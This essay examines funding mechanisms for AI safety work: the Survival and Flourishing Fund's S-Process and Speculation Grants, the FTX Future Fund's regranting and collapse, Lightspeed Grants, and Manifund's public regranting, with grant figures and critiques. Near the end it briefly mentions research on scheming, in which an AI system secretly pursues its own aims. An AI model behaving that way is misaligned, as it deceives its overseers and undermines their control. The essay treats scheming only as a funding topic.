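This could discourage the grants for which one well-informed person's judgment is most useful. Alice may know from working with a researcher that an odd idea deserves six months of funding. A Recommender who spends a few minutes on the application may see only that the idea is odd, so Alice would do better to back a familiar organization. The fund also warns that a low valuation may damage the reputations of both the grantee and the Speculator, and a new group has little else to support its reputation.

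Some features of the process weaken this pressure. The panel's membership changes every year, so Alice cannot rely on learning one group's tastes. Because the S-Process gives weight to a single enthusiastic Recommender, an unusual grant may need to win over only one. Speculators can also ignore the incentive and spend their whole budgets on projects the panel is unlikely to value.

Some of the first Speculators seem to have used that freedom. Of the 24 grants that the fund listed for 2022, eight were for education in mathematics, science and programming. They totaled $190,000 and included $30,000 for a math circle in Eugene, Oregon. Another $20,000 went to the Cave Exploration Society. Someone trying to impress a panel focused on humanity's long-term survival would not choose these grants, and the fund warned that such grants might not match its long-term vision.

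The formula seems to have a more serious gap in how it treats harm. The fund caps the value of a dollar at $1 but describes no penalty for a grant that does harm. If the lowest value is zero, a harmful grant costs Alice the same $50,000 as a useless one. A Speculator who wanted a larger budget could then reasonably gamble on a project with a small chance of great success and a larger chance of doing damage. The fund would have to rely on the Speculator's conscience and concern for their reputation to prevent this.

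### What $0.59 million measures

The fund recommended $34.33 million in the 2025 round. Speculators had already paid another $0.59 million beyond what the panel recommended for the same applicants. This excess was about 8 percent of the $7.67 million they had awarded to the groups in the published table, though it may not reflect the cost of their mistakes.

The whole excess comes from seven groups. The largest amounts were $150,000 for the Mathematical Metaphysics Institute, about $145,000 for the Center for AI Safety and $137,000 for the Secure AI Project. The panel wanted to fund all seven, but with less money. The table would not include applicants the panel rejected outright, and the $0.59 million figure seems to exclude them too.

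Grants to rejected applicants could add up to more than the published excess. The round considered about 120 proposals, and the table lists 88 recommendations. Most of the other 30 or so proposals probably had Speculation Grants too. If each received $40,000, the median in the table, Speculators paid about $1.8 million beyond the panel's recommendations. This is a rough guess, and rejected applicants may well have received smaller grants.

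A large excess also doesn't show that a grant was bad. MATS, the training program for alignment researchers, received a Speculation Grant of $885,000 in the second half of 2023. The fund's panel recommended only $48,000 for MATS, and Lightspeed Grants, which ran its own version of the S-Process that year, recommended about $298,000. The excess over both recommendations was about $539,000, almost as much as the total excess in the 2025 round. But the fund's Recommenders still thought well enough of MATS to recommend $289,000 for it in 2025.

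Agreement between Speculators and the panel is also weaker evidence than it looks, because some people serve as both. Five of the nine Recommenders who gave their names in 2025 are on the public list of Speculators. The software ignores their opinions of their own grants, but they may still share assumptions with the colleagues they judge. MIRI and Lightcone Infrastructure, whose leaders are on the list, received Speculation Grants of $215,000 and $150,000 that year. The table does not name the Speculator who approved each grant, so outsiders cannot check for conflicts of interest.

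### From emergency money to entry ticket

An applicant now needs a Speculation Grant to be sure of a place in the main round, even if the money is not urgent. For the 2026 round, applications closed on April 22 and Speculators had until May 6 to approve them. Recommenders can add an application that no Speculator has backed, but they rarely do. The Survival and Flourishing Fund reports that over 95 percent of the applications evaluated in past rounds had a Speculation Grant.

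Many of the 2025 grants look more like a way to get applications in front of the panel than emergency funding. SecureBio, which works on preventing pandemics, received $20,000 in advance and then a recommendation of $754,000. PIBBSS also received $20,000 before its recommendation of just over $1 million. Seven groups received exactly $10,000. Grants of this size would hardly have kept an established organization open.

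This is a fairly generous filter because an applicant has to persuade only one of about 40 people with different interests. That person must spend some of a limited budget, which discourages careless approvals. Speculators' incentive to predict the panel's judgment is more useful for filtering than for making unusual seed grants, since a filter should pass on the applications the panel will value. But no Speculator has to read any particular application, and the fund gives no feedback to applicants it does not recommend, so an unknown applicant whom all 40 overlook may never learn whether anyone considered the idea.

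In *SFF is very suboptimal*, Zach objects that applicants must waste effort on a second application explaining why they need money quickly, even when they don't. Ethan, who runs the company that operates the fund's programs, replied that both requests are on the same form and that applicants may leave the question about urgency blank. This answers the complaint about paperwork but doesn't explain why a group that can wait should depend on a program designed for groups that need money quickly.

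Speculators bring some continuity. *Considerations against s-process philanthropy* (2026) suggests that a permanent foundation can track an organization and attach conditions to its grants, but a temporary panel struggles to do either. One reply to the essay was that three to six Recommenders usually return each year, and that the 30 to 40 Speculators stay on between rounds. One commenter added that a foundation can also choose a project and look for people to carry it out. Another thought that Speculators could do part of this, but a further reply was that they have too little money, especially in biology, where a single grant may need to be hundreds of thousands of dollars.

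### The strain on the 2026 panel

The filter still let through far more applications than the panel could study. The 2026 round had about 200 proposals, up from about 120 the year before. Speculators approved over $8 million in April and May 2026, more than the $7.67 million in the whole 2025 table. Each approval guarantees that the panel will review the application, so larger budgets for Speculators can easily increase the Recommenders' workload.

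Mowshowitz (2026), who has been a Recommender four times, wrote in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that the process was "under a lot of strain", with over 200 applications even after the filtering. Recommenders are supposed to spend 30 hours on a round, which would be nine minutes for each application. Mowshowitz has consistently spent more, sometimes several times as much, and still felt short of time despite already knowing many of the applicants. No one could keep so many applications in mind, even with extensive notes. Being asked to go back to every application several times, often to little purpose, made this worse.

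Zach reported much the same. The fund asked Recommenders to spend one hour glancing at 150 to 200 applications and scoring their interest in each, or about 20 seconds per application. Zach thinks they read none of the applications in full and often saw colleagues relying on AI summaries. Ethan replied that Recommenders had to skim every proposal but form opinions on only 50. Even if they spent all 30 hours on those 50 and none in meetings, each proposal would get 36 minutes.

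Neither critic thought the results were poor. Mowshowitz was positive overall and praised the round's better software, larger budget and much stronger applicants. Zach guessed that the fund's decisions achieve over half of what a better system could with the same money. The overload also affects the Speculators, because the panel's curves determine their future budgets. When a Recommender has only minutes to assess an unfamiliar group, a famous name or a clear summary may count for more than it should, and a Speculator who backed someone unknown is likely to get a smaller budget as a result.

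Shorter applications would give everyone less to read, and Zach believes the length of the current form keeps promising projects from applying. Ethan expects a shorter form to attract more low-effort submissions, which would leave the panel with less attention for the careful ones.

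## 2022 and 2023: the Future Fund collapses and Lightspeed Grants runs one round

The Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund both depended on a few busy people reading many applications. In 2022 the Future Fund tried giving budgets to more than a hundred people and letting them find the grants themselves. The fund was part of FTX's charitable arm, and most of its money came from the exchange's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. It opened in February 2022 and planned to spend between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year, when the Long-Term Future Fund was spending roughly $9 million.

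### More than a hundred grantmakers

The program began with 21 regrantors and a six-month deadline. According to *The Future Fund's Regranting Program* (FTX Future Fund, 2022), regrantors had to come up with their own grants and handle all communication with grantees, while the fund reviewed proposals and sent the money. Its staff checked mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and compliance with charity rules. They were less likely to approve grants to organizations that already attracted the usual donors, because they wanted to fund new things. The fund also leaned toward regrantors who lacked easy access to money, and it kept their names private.

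In April the fund expanded the program to more than 100 regrantors and set aside over $100 million for them. Budgets ran from $100,000 to a few million dollars, with more near the bottom of that range. At least 50 other people could recommend grants but had no budget. Unlike speculators, who can earn only a larger budget, regrantors received pay for their work, based partly on whether the fund later chose to fund the projects they had started.

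By mid-June, regrantors had made 168 grants and investments worth about $31 million, according to the Future Fund's June 2022 update. Staff usually approved a proposal within 72 hours. One regrantor had read a paper on the Biological Weapons Convention by a law student, Braden Leach, and offered to fund him to work on biosecurity full-time. Leach had to answer a law firm's job offer soon. The fund approved a $175,000 grant within 24 hours, and he turned down the firm.

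Most regrants were seed grants, but most of the money went to larger ones. The 110 regrants under $50,000 totaled about $2 million, an average of $18,000. They included more than 20 grants of $3,000 to $20,000 for students' summer projects, mostly in AI safety, and $37,500 for AI safety research by Thomas Kwa. The eleven largest regrants totaled about $23 million, including $5 million for Ought, which was building an AI research assistant called Elicit. Across all sizes, AI received 60 regrants totaling $11 million.

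The fund's staff were pleased with regranting. They thought they would not otherwise have known about most of these opportunities, and it took less than half as much of their time per dollar as an open call, which had drawn over 1,700 applications and led to 69 grants. They also thought they would probably have approved about 80 percent of the regranted money without deferring to the regrantor. If so, the regrantors contributed mainly by finding people, and much less by backing ideas the staff would have rejected. Fewer than half of the regrantors had made any grants.

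The people who designed the program made this early assessment, and they said it was too soon to judge the new projects. The program kept growing, and regrantors had committed over $50 million by September 1, 2022, according to ChainCatcher's *The FTX charity fund Future Fund has committed over $210 million* (2022). People in the field were still discussing mistakes in the program's regrants in November 2026, as a later section describes.

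### Unpaid promises and unwelcome money

FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11, 2022. The Future Fund's team announced that they had resigned and that the fund would probably not honor its commitments. *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (Howcroft, 2023) describes the effect on Korbinian Kettnaker, who had just started a PhD at Cambridge relying on a $158,000 grant that had not yet arrived. Kettnaker's college set a deadline of January 31 for finding other funding. Kettnaker found none and left the next day.

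Grantees who had already received their money risked having to return it, because a bankrupt company's creditors can sometimes recover what it paid out shortly before it failed. Howcroft said the rule usually covers payments made in the 90 days before the filing. In February 2023 FTX asked recipients of its money to return it by the end of the month and said it might sue those who refused. Researchers living on Future Fund grants had to decide whether to keep spending them. About a dozen people who had received between $100,000 and $2 million from the fund contacted one American bankruptcy lawyer, who could not tell how hard FTX would pursue smaller sums.

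The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), which handled grants for several alignment projects, including MATS, returned all its FTX money. Effective Ventures, the charity that then hosted the Long-Term Future Fund, paid $26.8 million, equal to everything it had received from FTX in 2022, according to *EV updates FTX settlement and the future of EV*. It could pay this partly because donors agreed to let it use their money for the settlement, a reserve that individuals who had already spent their grants on rent did not have.

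Individual grantees faced the uncertainty for two years. *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* explains that the deadline for suing grantees passed in November 2024, so most grantees FTX had not sued by then should be safe. A grantee in New Zealand replied that a six-year limit might apply there, though nobody was likely to hire New Zealand lawyers over a small grant. Another had left the whole grant unspent and gave it to global health and poverty charities after the deadline passed.

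Other funders offered some help. Open Philanthropy paused most of its grants aimed at the long-term future but continued to consider urgent requests, especially small ones. It also invited Future Fund grantees affected by the collapse to apply, while warning that its funding bar was rising and that it might reject a sizeable fraction of them. It eventually spent $753,162 helping individual grantees change careers, a figure that excludes its support for organizations. Nonlinear, a small AI safety group, offered bridge grants of less than $10,000.

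Many others turned to the Long-Term Future Fund, which was running short of money itself. According to *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, each decision became harder because rejected applicants now had fewer other places to apply. One person who applied at the end of April 2023 wrote that they had emailed the fund twice over the next four months and heard nothing. A fund manager apologized and said the team had missed the emails.

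### A short form and a fixed date

Lightcone Infrastructure, Habryka's nonprofit, opened Lightspeed Grants in early June 2023 with $5 million to give away, most of it expected from Jaan Tallinn. Habryka had spent more than five years at the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund and thought both made applicants fill in too much and wait too long. Donors often made the wait longer by holding back to see whether someone else would pay first, which Habryka called "donor-chicken". A researcher might wait months for funding to test a small idea, and months more for funding to continue if the test went well.

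According to Lightcone Infrastructure's *Launching Lightspeed Grants (Apply by July 6th)*, the application should take one to two hours, and anyone likely to procrastinate could fill it in on a group call on Thursdays. Austin Chen, a founder of Manifund, described Manifund's own request in one line, "Regranting budgets for 5-20 offbeat individuals", and linked to an existing announcement for the project summary. The time estimate was probably optimistic for people applying alone, who had to include payroll and self-employment taxes in their budgets. One applicant pointed out that working these out could take longer than the rest of the form. Habryka told people in this position to apply anyway.

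Applicants could ask for $5,000 to $5 million. Individuals, nonprofits and projects without a legal entity could apply, and Hack Club Bank would receive the money for those who needed a fiscal sponsor. Unlike with a Speculation Grant, a lone researcher did not have to find a sponsor first.

About five evaluators judged the requests using a version of the S-Process. None of them served on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's panels immediately before or after, so applying to both gave an applicant two separate chances. Lightspeed also had its own way of splitting costs among evaluators. If four evaluators each wanted to give a group $1,000, the software charged each $250 and returned the other $750 for their next choice. Donors could see the results before deciding how much to give, and could still withdraw.

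Lightcone aimed to answer everyone within 60 days. Applicants who could not wait that long could explain why and ask for a decision within 14 days. Speculators from the Survival and Flourishing Fund made these urgent grants from their existing budgets. Applicants who requested an urgent grant could also stay in the main round.

### Six hundred requests

Lightspeed received about 600 requests. The standard amounts requested averaged $250,000 and totaled around $150 million, while the maximum amounts applicants could use totaled $350 million. Habryka identified $15 million to $20 million of grants that would have met the past standards of the two older funds, and guessed that more time would have revealed another $5 million to $10 million.

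Lightspeed eventually recommended $9.62 million, nearly twice the announced budget.

| Measure of demand | Amount | Share covered by $9.62 million |
|---|---|---|
| All requests at their maximum | $350 million | 2.7% |
| All requests at their standard size | $150 million | 6.4% |
| Good grants Habryka had found | $15–20 million | 48–64% |
| Good grants Habryka might have found with more time | $20–30 million | 32–48% |

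The bottom two rows are the better guide to what the field lost, because most funders would have rejected many of the requests whatever their budgets. They are one person's estimate, and the other evaluators presumably preferred some different grants. They also overstate the need that remained, because many applicants were asking other funders for the same money. The year before, the Future Fund's regrantors had given away about $31 million in under four months, enough to pay for all of Habryka's list.

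The Survival and Flourishing Fund published the results in a 2023 table alongside its own awards. The table lists 95 Lightspeed recipients, about one in six applicants, with a median award of about $55,000. Awards in the first of two tranches add up to about $5.7 million for 68 recipients. The second tranche added about $4 million, some of it for 27 applicants who had received nothing in the first. This fits Habryka's later account that extra money allowed Lightspeed to reverse some rejections.

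| Recipient | First tranche | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal | $438,000 | $493,000 |
| FAR AI | $411,600 | $472,577 |
| Palisade Research | $195,500 | $401,627 |
| MATS London | $185,300 | $282,300 |
| Apollo Research | $239,500 | $277,169 |
| Payor Alignment Research | $210,000 | $266,000 |
| Bloom's Trajectory Models Study | $0 | $52,000 |
| Carroll Developmental Interpretability | $31,900 | $50,900 |
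| Catalyze Impact | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Timaeus | $0 | $29,400 |

Several of these grants were follow-on funding. The Long-Term Future Fund had already paid for Palisade's first months and supported Joseph Bloom, presumably the Bloom in the table. Lightspeed also gave $197,659 to the Long-Term Future Fund, another small funder, to regrant. About $450,000 of the $9.62 million gave recipients no additional money, because they already had larger Speculation Grants that absorbed it.

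The recommendations for Timaeus show how much depended on who was judging. Lightspeed's evaluators recommended $29,400, and only from the second tranche. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's panel, using a similar method in the same half-year, recommended another $426,000. The two panels may have seen different budgets or plans at different stages, but a founder who had applied only to Lightspeed might reasonably have concluded that few people believed in the project.

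Five recipients got less than the $5,000 minimum request, including two who got $1,000 each. Given the typical cost of administering a grant, these awards may have cost more to process than they paid out. A $1,000 grant is also too small to fund six months of work on a problem, though it can pay for a plane ticket.

### Quick answers and slow checks

Lightcone had promised answers for the main round around the start of August, and it was nearly on time. On July 29 it told more than 200 applicants to expect a final decision on about August 14, and it began sending emails by August 8. Someone who applied on the last day therefore waited about five weeks, and someone who applied on the first day waited nine or ten.

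For a typical applicant, then, Lightspeed was no faster than the Long-Term Future Fund, whose median was 29 days. Lightspeed's advantage was that applicants knew when they would hear back. One commenter thought Lightspeed communicated much better than the Long-Term Future Fund and said they judged funders by how late their decisions were, since the real problem was uncertainty. They also thought the name had raised expectations too high. One of Habryka's colleagues had made a similar point at the launch, suggesting the name "Quite Fast Grants" for anything that took longer than about 24 hours.

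Habryka later recalled that everyone had heard within two weeks whether they would get one of the fast grants for urgent requests. But the July 29 email, sent more than three weeks after applications closed, told applicants who had chosen both routes that the time for fast grants was over. Some of them may have had no clear answer until then.

Payment was a weaker point. One applicant who asked for a fast decision got it within a week but was still waiting for the check two months later. They were able to wait, but said the delay would be a serious risk for anyone who had to plan around the money. Another applicant, who wanted to monitor wastewater in Nigeria, heard nothing for months because Lightcone's email had bounced. Lightcone found the error only after the applicant asked publicly.

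### Why Lightspeed did not return

Habryka had talked of later rounds with a separate team for urgent grants, but no second round followed. The first had taken about eight months of Lightcone's staff time, much of it Habryka's own, as well as honorariums of $20,000 for the evaluators. Habryka estimated that running Lightspeed regularly would cost about $500,000 a year, or 5 percent of the roughly $10 million it gave away, which is about what a cheap fiscal sponsor charges. Lightcone could not find anyone to pay for the work of choosing grants, though donors were willing to fund the grants themselves.

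Habryka blamed this partly on Open Philanthropy, which had told Lightcone that it would support only its work on LessWrong, an online forum. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023* (2023) lists slightly broader support, with $2.59 million over two years for LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects, and a $370,000 "exit grant" for everything else. Habryka accepted that it was reasonable for Open Philanthropy to leave Lightspeed to Tallinn, who was paying for its grants. But Lightspeed was meant to bring in other donors, and the published table attributes all $9.62 million to Tallinn. A funder that wanted the field to depend less on large donors had a reason to pay for a second attempt.

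The FTX collapse was also still causing problems for Lightcone, which had received about $4 million from FTX and, according to Habryka, had spent nearly all of it by the time of the collapse. Lightcone ran out of money in early 2023 and was in debt until about the third quarter, a period that included the whole Lightspeed round. Habryka says that Lightcone offered the bankruptcy estate a large part of its remaining assets, and that the estate refused without making a counteroffer. On May 13, 2024, FTX sued Lightcone and its fiscal sponsor, the Center for Applied Rationality (*FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al*, PacerMonitor, 2024). The suit came too late to explain why there was no round in the winter of 2023, but it made a 2024 round much harder to run.

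The lack of a proper public record cannot have helped attract new donors either. Lightcone never published its own list of grants, and Habryka later agreed that it should have. For 68 of the 95 recipients, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's table gives the purpose only as "TBD via Lightspeed Grant announcement". A donor can learn that "Fox Agency Research" received $32,500, but not what the research was or why the evaluators liked it. In *Podcast Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, a 2026 conversation with Chen, Habryka was still very happy with the round but said its message had been aimed at applicants, and that the next version would have to explain to donors what they would get out of it.

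## Manifund, 2023 to 2026: named experts give from personal budgets in public

Manifund started regranting in the same summer as Lightspeed's round, but it publishes on its website the proposal, the amount, and the regrantor's name and reasons. Its first regrantors were volunteers, unlike the Future Fund's.

### How a regrant works

Timaeus got its first money this way in August 2023. Jesse Hoogland's team wanted six months to find out whether developmental interpretability, which studies how structure forms inside a neural network as it trains, was worth pursuing. A regrant goes through these steps:

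1. The recipient posts a proposal on the website. Anyone may do this, but regrantors also look for people themselves and ask them to apply.
2. A regrantor commits money and publishes a reason. Evan Hubinger, by then at Anthropic, had mentored Hoogland. He gave $100,000 and called the team "quite capable of tackling this problem".
3. Other regrantors and members of the public can add money. Three more regrantors brought the total for Timaeus to $143,200.
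4. Manifund's staff check the grant and get an agreement signed.
5. Manifund credits the recipient's account on the site, and the recipient withdraws the money to a bank.

At launch, Manifund expected the whole process to take less than two weeks from the first conversation. By 2025 it could get money into a recipient's bank account less than a week after the recommendation, if the recipient needed it that fast. One grantee said other funders had taken up to nine months to pay what they had promised.

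Manifund's staff check that each grant is legitimate, legal and consistent with the charity's mission. Charities and individuals are eligible, companies sometimes are, and political campaigns generally are not. Manifund can veto any grant but expects to defer to its regrantors often. It looks more closely at projects in which the regrantor is involved.

Manifund leaves it to each regrantor to judge whether the research is good. In its review of 2023, Manifund said it found regrantors' decisions very hard to judge because they relied on expertise its staff lacked. At the launch, a former member of the Long-Term Future Fund's team suggested that Manifund copy the fund's system of averaging several people's scores. Manifund replied that votes made sense above some threshold, perhaps $100,000, but that it would rather move quickly on grants under about $20,000. Regrantors acting alone have since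 made grants of $200,000 and $250,000.

Publishing everything can expose applicants' private information. One early proposal concerned medical expenses, and a commenter thought only donors should see such details. Another pointed out that the risk is lower for applicants with common names, because an employer searching for them would probably find someone else. Manifund sent people with sensitive projects to other funders, including the Long-Term Future Fund, which has now closed.

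### From $1.5 million to a $5 million target

The program began when Manifund met an anonymous donor, "D", in May 2023. D wanted to give away $1.5 million through regrantors and chose five well-known experts, who could each spend up to about $400,000. Manifund thought five were too few and added eleven more with about $50,000 each, mostly from general funding it had received from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. These eleven had less than a quarter of the money, but by Manifund's count they started 11 grants and supported 41, while D's experts started 5 and supported 15.

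The 2024 cohort left a thinner record. Regrantors gave about $1.9 million in 2023 and $2.0 million in the 2025 cycle, which ran from April 2025 to June 2026. Subtracting both from the total of $5.1 million leaves roughly $1.2 million for the time between. Richardson, in *What makes a good "regrant"?*, picked out three grants from that period as poor fits for the program:

- Leopold Aschenbrenner gave $200,000 to Epoch AI, a forecasting group, for a new test of AI abilities. The proposal was confidential, so the public learned very little about it, and Richardson worried that the test might help AI companies build more capable models.
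- Dan Hendrycks gave $250,000 to a publication run by Hendrycks's own organization, the Center for AI Safety.
- Adam Gleave gave $100,000 to SaferAI, a French policy group that Richardson thought might be growing too fast for its inexperienced leaders.

Together they total $550,000, nearly half of that period's money if the subtraction is right. Two of the regrantors gave reasonable defenses. Gleave said that SaferAI could not take Open Philanthropy's money and was one of very few policy groups with any influence in the European Union. Hendrycks objected that the publication was only two weeks old when Richardson judged it, and that an earlier grant for a test of dangerous knowledge in AI models would have been a fairer example.

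For 2025, Manifund raised $2.25 million and announced ten regrantors, including Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research and Joel Becker of METR, which measures what AI models can do. The regrantors shared a budget of $2.1 million, and Manifund expected them to give early projects $5,000 to $50,000 each. Manifund asks large donors to contribute 5 percent to its running costs.

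Manifund's plan for 2026 depends on how much it raises. With $2 million, it would give 10 to 15 regrantors starting budgets of $100,000 each. With $5 million, it would give 15 proven regrantors $200,000 each and 20 others $50,000 each. Those budgets add up to $4 million, and the remaining $1 million would presumably go to running costs and extra money for regrantors who choose well. Manifund later published a list of 34 people it wanted as regrantors and offered each a $50,000 budget if it raised $2 million. Many had agreed, but others had not yet said whether they were interested.

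Many of Manifund's best regrantors worked at AI companies and hold shares that have become valuable, so Manifund wants them to pay part of their own budgets. Anyone with at least $50,000 to give can also become a fully self-funded regrantor. Manifund acts as fiscal sponsor, gets the agreements signed and sends the money, so the donor can support an independent researcher whom a donor-advised fund would struggle to pay. If the donor lends to a company or invests in it, any proceeds generally go back into the donor's Manifund account for further grants.

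Manifund has published these targets but not how much it has raised so far, and its list of candidates still depended on raising $2m. In 2023 Manifund hoped that good public grants would persuade other people to add to the regrantors' budgets, but very few did. Open Philanthropy and Lightspeed also turned down early requests for funding.

Relying on AI employees also ties the program to the price of AI shares. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80 percent of their value or revenue within two years. One person he consulted thought the chance was "not that low". Chen suspects that Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, the field's two largest individual donors, are also heavily exposed to AI. If so, a crash would shrink the self-funded budgets and applicants' other sources of funding at the same time.

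Donors also have to trust the organization that holds the money. *Caroline Ellison has joined Manifund* (Chen and Carol, 2026) disclosed in September that "Carol", who had been helping Manifund's users since July, was Caroline Ellison, who ran FTX's sister trading firm and served a prison sentence for her part in the fraud. Chen believes in redemption and wanted to give her a chance to contribute again. Some donors will respect that, but letting users deal with her under another name for two months was an odd lapse for a charity that prides itself on openness.

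### Where the money went

By mid-2026 Manifund had counted 331 grants, totaling $5.1 million, from 22 regrantors to 201 projects. That averages about $15,000 a grant and $25,000 a project, but few grants were close to the average. In the 2025 cycle, half of the 146 grants were for about $6,500 or less.

| Size of grant, 2025 cycle | Grants | Total | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $5,000 | 54 | $93,000 | 5% |
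| $5,000 to $24,999 | 72 | $722,000 | 36% |
| $25,000 to $99,999 | 16 | $668,000 | 34% |
| $100,000 or more | 4 | $500,000 | 25% |

The smallest grants included $600 for someone to present a poster at a conference in Tokyo and $502 for a researcher's trip from China.

The eight best-funded projects received over half of the money. Forethought, which studies how society might handle superintelligent AI, got $365,000 from five regrantors in February 2026. Ethan Perez, who gave it $100,000, wrote that its work had already been among the biggest influences on his own research. Lightcone Infrastructure got $135,000, and Apart Research, a training program whose funding was about to run out, got $115,000. None of these three groups was new, and together they received about 31 percent of the cycle's money, which therefore did not go to the kind of project Manifund had said it wanted to seed. Lyptus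 Research, an early-stage group in Sydney, fits that description much better and received $150,000, all from Becker.

The regrantors differed just as much. Nanda and Becker together gave about 40 percent of the money. Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, made 38 grants totaling only about $215,000. Richard Ngo, an independent researcher, made three grants totaling $120,000, of which $100,000 went to Apart. Three of the ten regrantors announced for 2025 have no grants on the dashboard. The cohort spent nearly all of its budget, so these three may have withdrawn or passed their budgets on.

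### Who gets a budget

The main decision for Manifund and its donors is whom to trust with a budget. In its 2026 list, Manifund asks for at least one of three qualities, which it calls taste, dealflow and hustle. Taste means a record of spotting good people and projects early. Dealflow is a supply of opportunities that other funders have not seen, which a manager or mentor may get through their job. Hustle includes actively looking for grants to make and helping recipients afterwards, and Manifund would like people to spend at least five hours a month on this work.

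In 2025 Manifund also mostly avoided professional grantmakers, who can already get money to the people they like. It made an exception for Aidan O'Gara of Longview, a philanthropic advisory group that rarely considers grants under $200,000. For 2026 it is more eager to include professionals, because they also come across grants that are too small or strange for their employers.

Regrantors who choose well can get larger budgets. Within weeks of the launch, Manifund added $50,000 each to the budgets of Hubinger and Marcus Abramovitch, who had made good early grants. Manifund has no formula like the one that raises and lowers Speculators' budgets. Its regrantors don't have to guess what a panel will think, but they do depend on the opinion of Manifund's small staff.

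Nearly all of the first cohort lived in the United States, many of them around San Francisco, and one commenter argued that this wasted regranting's main advantage. Regranting is supposed to find people whom the usual funders miss, which is hard if the regrantors all know the same people. Manifund agreed that geography mattered and asked for introductions elsewhere. One regrantor who lived in Latin America replied that location had basically no effect on what they funded, so moving budgets abroad may not be enough. Three years later, Manifund's list of 34 candidates has a category for people with unusual networks, which contains one person, a college student on leave who works at an AI safety center.

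### What a public endorsement adds

Abramovitch, Rachel Weinberg and Ryan Kidd also gave money to Timaeus when Hubinger backed it, and Manifund says Weinberg and Kidd did so because of his support. Hoogland later told Richardson that the public backing had made the work credible while the idea was new, and was "pretty sure" it had helped the team win money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Donors on the site likewise added $12,000 to the $9,000 that Nanda and Kidd gave for Arb Research's survey of AI safety work. Nanda was afterwards less convinced than Richardson that the survey had been a particularly good grant.

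How much later endorsements add depends on whether those experts judged the project for themselves. Suppose that one proposal in five is good, and that an expert is three times as likely to back a good proposal as a bad one. One endorsement raises the chance that a project is good from 20 percent to 43 percent, and four independent endorsements raise it to 95 percent. If three of the four experts simply trusted the first, the chance is still 43 percent, but a foundation that counts the names could easily believe it is 95 percent.

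Timaeus falls somewhere in between. Kidd helped run the program in which Hubinger had mentored Hoogland, so Kidd may well have already had an opinion of the team, though it would have come from much the same setting as Hubinger's. Elsewhere, some regrantors clearly followed others. Joel Becker reports in *some fun lessons i learned as a junior regrantor* that other regrantors agreed with or deferred to his reasoning on four of his eight projects in 2023. Forethought's backing looks more independent, since Perez described how Forethought had affected his own research and Nanda explained how its strategic work might matter. But two other regrantors gave Forethought $15,000 with no reason shown on the dashboard.

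The written reasons are therefore more informative than the number of named funders, because a careful reader can see what each funder knew. Private recommendations carry the same risk of double counting, but readers can't check the reasons behind them. Manifund has also started to collect other funders' grants in a public database called *Trace*, though a list of amounts cannot show whether one funder copied another.

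Regrantors can also make the opposite mistake of waiting for each other. Chen recalled a "game of chicken" over Timaeus and Apollo Research, in which everyone thought the groups were obviously good but nobody knew whose budget the money should come from. Becker sometimes made a small grant to show interest and get the funding started. Most regrants still come from one person, but at least two regrantors backed seven of the eight largest projects in the 2025 cycle.

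### A first $100,000 against a last $100,000

Manifund's main argument for part-time regrantors is that a donor with $100,000 to spare might do better giving it to a researcher than to a professional grantmaker, even if the professional is the better judge. The researcher usually knows a few promising people whom no funder has noticed, and will fund the best of them first. A professional who moves tens of millions of dollars a year has already made the best grants they know of, so their last $100,000 goes to something just above the funding bar. Manifund adds that finding another regrantor is easier than hiring, training and managing another foundation employee.

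Regrantors can also spend more time on each dollar. Thirteen people working five hours a month would put in 780 hours a year, or one hour for about every $2,600 of a $2 million program. The new grantmaker in Muehlhauser's estimate would have one hour for every $15,000. The regrantors' time is unpaid, but many of them would otherwise spend it on research.

Becker's experience only partly supports the argument. In 2023 he committed about $51,000 to eight projects. He had expected his unusually large professional network to be his advantage, but only one grant came from asking that network for recommendations, and only one from something he would have known anyway. He suspects that $50,000 was too little to attract the most valuable tips, such as the name of someone who ought to start an organization. He did approach people, and three of the eight asked for funding only because of him, so a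 fund that waits for applications would have missed them.

Becker also expects each regrantor's choices to get worse faster than a central fund's, because one person soon runs out of good leads. Hobbhahn may have reached that point in December 2025. He gave $25,000, about half of his remaining budget, to Lightcone Infrastructure, and wrote that this was not what he had wanted it for. He had meant to fund individuals who study scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims. If Becker is right, the best part of Manifund's $5 million plan is the twenty new budgets of $50,000. The fifteen budgets of $200,000 would take three times as much money in total and go to people who have probably already made their most obvious grants.

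The program's worst early problem was that regrantors were not spending the money. D's experts were busy, and Manifund concluded that $400,000 was too little to make them look for grants. Hubinger was the exception and made nine grants. Much of the large budget seemed likely to go unspent until three regrantors, including Hubinger, sent in a rush of recommendations in the last weeks of 2023. They recommended more money in grants than Manifund had, so it refused two grants it would normally have approved. Manifund apologized to both applicants and accepted that the best opportunities were unlikely to have all appeared at the end of the year.

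It seems to have largely fixed this. In the 2025 cycle, regrantors gave between about $260,000 and $580,000 each quarter. But Manifund still has a reason to choose people who are too busy, because famous regrantors make it easier to raise money. Chen admits this, and also defends them by arguing that competent people are usually busy.

Regrantors do fund people they know, as critics complain, and to some extent the method is meant to work that way. Hubinger had mentored Hoogland, and Richardson calls the Timaeus grant the "sweet spot" because donors could use what Hubinger privately knew. Gleave gave $10,500 for teaching materials to Matthew Farrugia-Roberts, a former student and current collaborator. This puts strangers at a disadvantage. In 2023 they posted about 150 proposals on the site, but Manifund found that regrantors generally preferred projects they had started themselves. Chen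 did spend half of his own budget on proposals from strangers, and about 40 members of the public gave $95,000. Still, an applicant with no connections had a better chance of a proper reading at the Long-Term Future Fund.

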